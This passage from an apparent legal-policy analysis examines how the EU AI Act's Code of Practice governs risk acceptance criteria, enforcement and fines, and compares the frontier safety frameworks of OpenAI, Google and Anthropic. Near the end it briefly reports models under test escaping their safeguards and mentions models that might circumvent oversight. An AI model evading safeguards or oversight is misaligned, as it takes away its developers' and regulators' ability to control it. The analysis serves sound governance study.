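A provider that sets its limit at one in 200 in its Framework and then accepts four times that risk does not automatically break the law. The Commission can fine a provider that has "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and the Code is not part of the Regulation. The Commission would therefore have to prove that the provider failed to assess and mitigate the risk as Article 55(1)(b) requires. The provider's own documents would make that fairly easy. Having given reasons in its Framework why one in 200 was the most it could accept, the provider would struggle to argue that four times as much was adequate.

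The company would also lose the benefit of the Code, because it would no longer be adhering to Commitment 4 and would have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. It might be able to do so if it had found a better method after writing the Framework, but then it should have updated the Framework first.

The breach of the Code and the breach of Article 55 can come apart when a company is stricter than its rivals:

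| | Limit in the Framework | Rate at release | Measure 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | One in 1,000 | One in 800 | Broken |
| Company B | One in 100 | One in 150 | Kept |

Attacks on Company B's model succeed more than five times as often as attacks on Company A's. If either company has failed to mitigate its risk under Article 55, it is more likely to be B, but A's failure is far easier for the AI Office to spot. If the Office checked only whether companies kept to their own limits, companies would learn to choose loose ones, so it has to examine the limits as well.

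If a provider released a dangerous model, the Commission would probably first use interim measures or request that the provider restrict or withdraw it, because a fine comes too late to prevent harm. Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time in court.

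A company that hid the result would face greater legal risk, because Article 101(1)(b) lets the Commission fine a provider that supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This clearly covers false answers to a formal request under Article 91. Whether it also covers a false statement in a Model Report is less certain, because a signatory submits the report under the Code and not in reply to a request. The wording is broad enough to include such a statement, but the AI Office could remove the doubt by formally requesting the same information.

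Businesses that build products on another company's model can also start a case. On 31 July 2026 the Commission opened a channel for them, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complaint has to be that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, so citing only Commitment 4 would not be enough.

EU consumer law is a less obvious route to enforcement. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business can mislead consumers by advertising that it follows a code and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in it, if this is likely to affect their decisions to buy. A signatory that advertised its adherence and ignored Measure 4.2 might fall under this rule, but consumers and national authorities would struggle to prove it had ignored the measure because companies need not publish the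 criteria in full.

### A provider with no signature and no criteria

A provider that has not signed the Code cannot breach it, but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. Read literally, this requirement applies to any provider that does not adhere to a code *or* does not comply with a harmonised standard. It would therefore cover every signatory as long as no standard exists. The legislators must have meant providers that do neither.

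A hypothetical developer illustrates this case better than Meta, which published its own thresholds before it refused to sign. This developer tests its model, adds every safeguard it reasonably can, and releases the model without defining how much risk is too much. It would argue that it has done the mitigation Article 55 requires. This defence is credible because the Act probably does not oblige a provider to set a limit in advance.

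If the AI Office asked, the developer would still have to explain why it had not added more safeguards. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with those in an adequate code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. The lack of acceptance criteria would be the most obvious difference between the developer's measures and the code's. The developer could explain it by showing, for instance, that the next safeguard would have made the model useless while barely reducing the danger. If it could say only that it had done its best, the Commission would have good grounds for finding its means of compliance inadequate.

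The Commission may not reject an alternative merely because it differs from the Code. That would make the Code compulsory, and the legislators have just abolished the only procedure that might have had this effect. In practice, an official who has read a dozen Frameworks built around tiers will tend to see a document without tiers as incomplete rather than merely different.

The Commission otherwise has the same powers over a non-signatory as over a signatory. It can request information, evaluate the model, ask for mitigation and fine the provider, up to the same maximum. It could also treat a failure to demonstrate adequate means of compliance as an infringement of Article 55(2) in its own right. That would be a more doubtful basis for a large fine, because EU law normally requires the authority to prove the infringement in proceedings that can end in a penalty.

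### How Code commitments affect a fine

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine.

The Commission has said that it may treat a signatory's commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor. This makes sense where a company kept its commitments but still fell short of Article 55, because it made a serious attempt to comply. Non-signatories cannot rely on such commitments, although a good safety programme would presumably count in their favour under the general requirement of proportionality.

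It makes little sense to reward a provider for signing the Code if it then ignored its commitments. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says that signatories may face additional penalties for breaking their commitments. This is an overstatement if it means a separate fine, but a broken commitment can increase the fine for breaching Article 55. A provider that set a limit in writing, recorded that its model exceeded it and launched the model anyway can hardly claim that it acted by accident. The maximum fine is 3 per cent or €15 million, whether or not the provider broke a commitment.

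A careful provider has more to gain than to lose from signing the Code. But a provider that expects pressure to launch a model it considers unsafe might reasonably prefer not to leave such a clear record.

### Whether courts can interpret the Code

Any provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts. Recital 169, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 169*, confirms this for all decisions under the Act, and the Court of Justice can change the amount of a fine. Judges hearing such a challenge might well have to decide what Measure 4.1 means by an "appropriate" tier or safety margin. It is a separate question whether the Code is also part of EU law, which would allow a national court to ask the Court of Justice to interpret it directly.

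The closest precedents concern harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier after crushed stone containing pyrite caused a building to crack. The dispute partly concerned a European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, because the Commission had initiated and supervised the work and had given the standard legal effects by publishing its reference. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the seller had broken the contract.

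The Court went further in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). To protect copyright, the Commission had refused two non-profit organisations free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

Much of this reasoning applies to the Code. The AI Office organised and supervised the drafting, and the Code has effects under Articles 55(2) and 101 only because the authorities assessed it as adequate. The main difference is that the Code lacks the presumption of conformity on which the Court relied in both cases. The legislators' remark in the Omnibus about "limited legal effect" also weighs against treating the Code as part of EU law in the sense of *James Elliott*. It is therefore uncertain whether the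 Court would do so.

The code may not need to be binding for the Court of Justice to interpret it. In *Grimaldi* (1989) the Court agreed to interpret a recommendation, which is by definition non-binding, and in *FBF v ACPR* (2021) it reviewed the validity of non-binding guidelines from the European Banking Authority. The Commission has formally endorsed the code, so the Court can probably interpret it too, at least through the decision that endorsed it.

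A question about the Code would most likely reach the Court of Justice through a private lawsuit, since national authorities do not enforce Article 55. A victim of a cyberattack might sue a developer for negligence and argue that a careful company would have applied a wider safety margin. The national court could then ask the Court of Justice what the Code requires. The national court would not have to treat a breach of the Code as proof of negligence, or compliance as a defence, just as the Irish court did not have to decide the contract dispute by the standard.

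The companies' acceptance criteria are not EU law, even if the Code is. The Court could explain what makes a tier appropriate, but each company sets out its tiers in its own Framework. The right of access that the non-profits won in 2024 covers the standards, but not a company's own account of how it meets them.

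## How signatories have set their criteria and how the AI Office checks them

A signatory sets out its tiers and limits in its Framework, which outsiders seldom see in full. Under Commitment 10, as Zacherl reproduces it, signatories send the full Framework and the Model Reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only "as necessary".

Companies have nevertheless published a good deal, partly because of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it released its own in December 2025. A company that already has to do this gives up little by also publishing a summary for Europe.

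### What three signatories have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. In its announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts of that older framework.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, has a section on "risk acceptance determination", almost the same term as the Code uses. Google does not describe this document as the Framework that it gives the AI Office. Google DeepMind (2025) had added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" the previous September, two months after the Code came out. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Code influenced Google.

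Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go further, including the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for California's SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments says the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements", which could include the Code.

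All three main documents set levels for chemical and biological weapons, so this risk is the easiest to compare.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | *Frontier Governance Framework*, 28 May 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, 17 April 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Written for the Code? | Yes, as a public summary | Not described as such | No, a voluntary policy |
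| Main levels | Tier 2: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Tier 3: it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human intervention | Critical level: the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower level covers significant harm | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. At a higher level, it replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones |
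| Measurable? | In words, with test scores set in advance but not given | In words, with no test scores given | In words, with no detailed tests fixed in advance |
| What follows | Safeguards suited to the model's capabilities, not listed by tier | A review of the remaining risk, a written safety case and stronger security at the critical level | Existing filters, access controls and security at the lower level, extended to more uses at the higher one |
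| Safety margin | Yes, without a figure | Yes, through earlier "alert thresholds", without a figure | A "strong argument" for safety instead of a numerical margin |
| Argument that the risk is acceptable | Promised for each model, but with no stated limit | Automatic below every level, case by case above | Risk Reports discuss whether the benefits justify the risks |

The three companies set similar levels. Each distinguishes, roughly, between a model that helps amateurs make known weapons and one that does something more dangerous, although Google's lower level depends on the amount of harm. The companies differ more in how they show that the risk is acceptable once a model reaches a level.

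### Whether the tiers are measurable

Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, but none of the levels in the table contains a number that a tester could check. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", yet its Tier 3 depends on whether a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two competent testers could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened".

OpenAI's method partly deals with this. Before deployment, the company runs tests that approximate the danger and compares the results with performance levels it set beforehand. A low score can help rule out a new tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also consults experts and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. The full Framework may well include the preset levels. If not, it is hard to see how the tiers meet Measure 4.1.

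A model reaches Google's critical level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. This definition is closer to what people fear than a test score is, but Google has to estimate the harm before it can apply the level.

Some levels for automated AI research are easier to check only because they describe something that has already happened. Google's lower level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so Google could recognise it only after using the model. Anthropic's threshold can be met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. In its example, a field that normally improves ninefold a year would have to improve 81-fold in a year, which is two years' progress at the normal rate (9 × 9). Anthropic also counts an acceleration that it expects but has not yet seen,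 which makes the threshold more useful for deciding whether to go ahead.

Measurement has also become harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. A model could therefore be close to a tier without the company knowing how close, which is the situation a safety margin is meant for.

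### Safety margins without figures

OpenAI says that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins", much as the Code requires. Its one concrete example is that it has treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the capability found in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

In August 2026, after testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). That level presumably corresponds to Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI treats Astra as having reached Tier 3, it needs a fourth cyber tier, because Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

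Google builds its margin into alert thresholds, which it sets "marginally earlier" than its critical levels. These thresholds are meant to warn the company that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google may tighten them if fast progress makes the margin seem inadequate. It may also revise a threshold after a model has crossed it, provided it finds that the risks remain acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This may be reasonable, since an alert triggered too early gives little information, but a margin that the company can move after seeing the result protects less than a fixed one.

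Companies have a practical reason for leaving out figures. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for model growth between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and it changed the policy. This problem concerned a margin for model growth, so it does not excuse a company from putting a figure on an error it can measure, such as how often attackers get past its filters.

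### The missing tier for manipulation

OpenAI's summary contains three tiers each for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. It has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release.

The Code requires signatories to define a tier for manipulation. OpenAI's full Framework may contain one that the summary omits. But the company says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, and Commitment 3 requires an estimate for every risk on its list. By OpenAI's own account, its assessment of manipulation is therefore incomplete, and the final decision about that risk is probably no better founded.

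Google has shown that a company can at least define a risk tier for manipulation. Its exploratory level applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google gives no test for this and warns that it may change the level substantially. The industry objection that developers can't measure manipulation well therefore still has some force, but it is an objection to the Code's list of risks and doesn't justify a signatory skipping manipulation.

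### Counting a competitor's weak safeguards

In its document, Google automatically treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's levels. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted such misuse. It also considers other companies' models, reasoning that releasing its own probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards.

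The reasoning is sound for one release but can fail across the industry. Suppose three companies have equally capable models with weak protection against criminal hackers. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, because a gang could use either of the others. All three could release their models on that ground, and the total risk would stay high even though nobody had accepted it.

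The Code doesn't clearly forbid this. It concerns risks "stemming from the model", which arguably means the risk that the model adds. Commitment 6 makes a similar comparison by exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. But that exemption doesn't cover safety mitigations, and the model must be less capable than the other one, not just equally capable. Google would also have to justify how its test ensures that the risk is acceptable, which becomes very difficult if its competitors use the same test.

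Google also allows weaker security than it recommends when it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's parameters outweigh the risks. Measure 4.1 does not mention benefits. A company could defend such a trade-off as part of its own idea of acceptable risk, but the people who benefit from a release may not be the ones harmed if it goes wrong.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

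Anthropic, now a signatory, said it intended to sign the Code in part because the Code promotes transparency, safety and accountability. When it said this, its own policy still contained the promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause if its safeguards fell behind a model's capabilities.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The new version no longer contains the unilateral promise. It separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Some further commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

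Anthropic cites a collective action problem as the reason. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

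In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own views and not Anthropic's, Holden Karnofsky expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair point, but it does not settle what the Code requires of Anthropic, because a signatory can revise its Framework but not Measure 4.2.

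Anthropic describes its old approach as reducing its models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", regardless of what others did. That is very close to Measure 4.2, which has no exception for a race with competitors. The new Risk Reports instead address whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or releasing a model. A company could conclude that they do, for instance because a less careful rival would otherwise take its place, and still consider the risk too high in absolute terms.

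The two can still be formally consistent. Anthropic has not claimed that its new policy replaces its duties under the Code, and it says it will address regulatory requirements in separate documents. Its EU Framework can therefore contain a stricter rule than its voluntary policy, and dropping a commitment from the policy does not breach the Framework.

Anthropic's policy and the Code could conflict in the situation that worries Anthropic, where rivals release dangerous models and Anthropic's next model fails its own acceptance criteria. The policy's reasoning would favour going ahead, while the Code would require Anthropic to add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic could try to make its criteria take competitors into account, as Google has done, so that the same model would pass. It would then have to persuade the AI Office that this was a justification and not a disguised exception.

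Anthropic could also keep the model out of the EU and release it elsewhere. That would probably satisfy the Act, which applies to models placed on the EU market. It might still break Measure 4.2, which also covers development and use, although the legal basis for that part of the measure is weak. On the most natural reading, Anthropic is still committed to stopping in Europe in circumstances where it no longer promises to stop in general.

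Anthropic's policy also contains an argument for outside supervision. The company concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says that third parties would ideally decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. The AI Office is one of the few bodies that could do this, but under the Code, each company writes the standard its own case must meet.

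### How outsiders have assessed the frameworks

METR's template of November 2025 is the most useful public guide to what a Framework should contain. METR printed it beside its August draft and marked the source of each part. The categories are:

- text based on the specific items that Measure 1.1 says a Framework must include, or on the AI Act;
- text based on the same measure's general requirement to describe how the company assesses and mitigates risk;
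- text based on SB 53;
- text based on none of these, such as examples of methods and best practices.

METR interprets the general requirement to mean that a Framework must explain how the company will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, which include the acceptance determination. METR includes best practices because Commitment 1 calls for a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. On that reading, a company that copied what its competitors normally do would not meet that commitment.

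The marking also shows how a company can use one document to comply with two laws. Under SB 53, a company has to publish how it approaches matters such as international standards and industry best practice. Under the Code, it must also justify its criteria to a regulator and act on them. A framework that only describes the company's process might therefore be enough for California but not for the EU.

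METR did not grade any real company against Commitment 4, but its template can be compared with the published documents. Unlike METR's cyber tiers, those in OpenAI's summary have no success rate on tests and no list of safeguards. The summary also doesn't forecast when the company will reach the next tier. The Code requires the safeguards and the forecast in the full Framework, so omitting them from a summary is not a breach, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

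*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, considers the new version an improvement, mainly because of the additional lower levels and stronger security. But it finds the new section on governance thin and objects that Google still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". The review assesses Google's safety policy, not its compliance with the Code, but it is relevant to Commitment 4 because Google's governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

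Anthropic has gone somewhat further in inviting checks. It publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. These reports are not the Model Reports that the AI Office receives. Outside reviewers can judge Anthropic's reasoning but have no say over a model's release.

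### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Companies received the AI Office's first information requests on 29 August 2026. The Commission has not named these companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office asked any of them to defend their acceptance criteria. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that a company has broken the rules.

The requests followed a summer in which models being tested at several companies escaped their safeguards, and OpenAI responded by changing its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes include a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked its stronger safeguards to the risks of developing and testing models internally.

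The *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. Google similarly requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release, although it also requires adequate security during development. Measure 4.2 of the Code applies to development and internal use as well. A company can argue that the risk of misuse is acceptable at that stage because outsiders have no access to the model, but that argument does not work for a model that causes harm by itself during a test.

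If the rewrite leads OpenAI to change its EU Framework, the AI Office will see the new criteria before anyone else outside the company. OpenAI must send the Office an update within five business days of confirming it, but allows itself 30 days to publish the reasons for a material change to its public document.

The Office could already base useful questions on the published documents. It could ask OpenAI how it decides that the risk of manipulation is acceptable without estimating that risk. It could ask Google whether a model would still pass if its competitors had strong safeguards, and Anthropic what it would do under its EU Framework if a rival released a dangerous model first. These questions concern the companies' reasoning, so the Office could ask them without setting a limit of its own.

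Checking signatories' criteria will require technical expertise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide, and that enforcement is split between the AI Office and national authorities. The shortage of expertise matters more here than the split, because only the Commission enforces Article 55. An official can easily see that a Framework has no tier for manipulation, but needs specialist knowledge to judge whether a cyber tier is too high.

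Companies also revise their documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely. Most such revisions are probably improvements. But the AI Office has to check each change to a signatory's Framework, and a criterion it examined in spring may no longer apply to a model released in autumn.

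The Code can also be revised. Article 56(8) tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating the review and adaptation of codes as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no deadline. The companies' documents suggest two revisions that would help. The Code could either explain how to measure manipulation or let signatories use another kind of criterion for it, and it could state whether a competitor's weak safeguards may ever make a risk acceptable.
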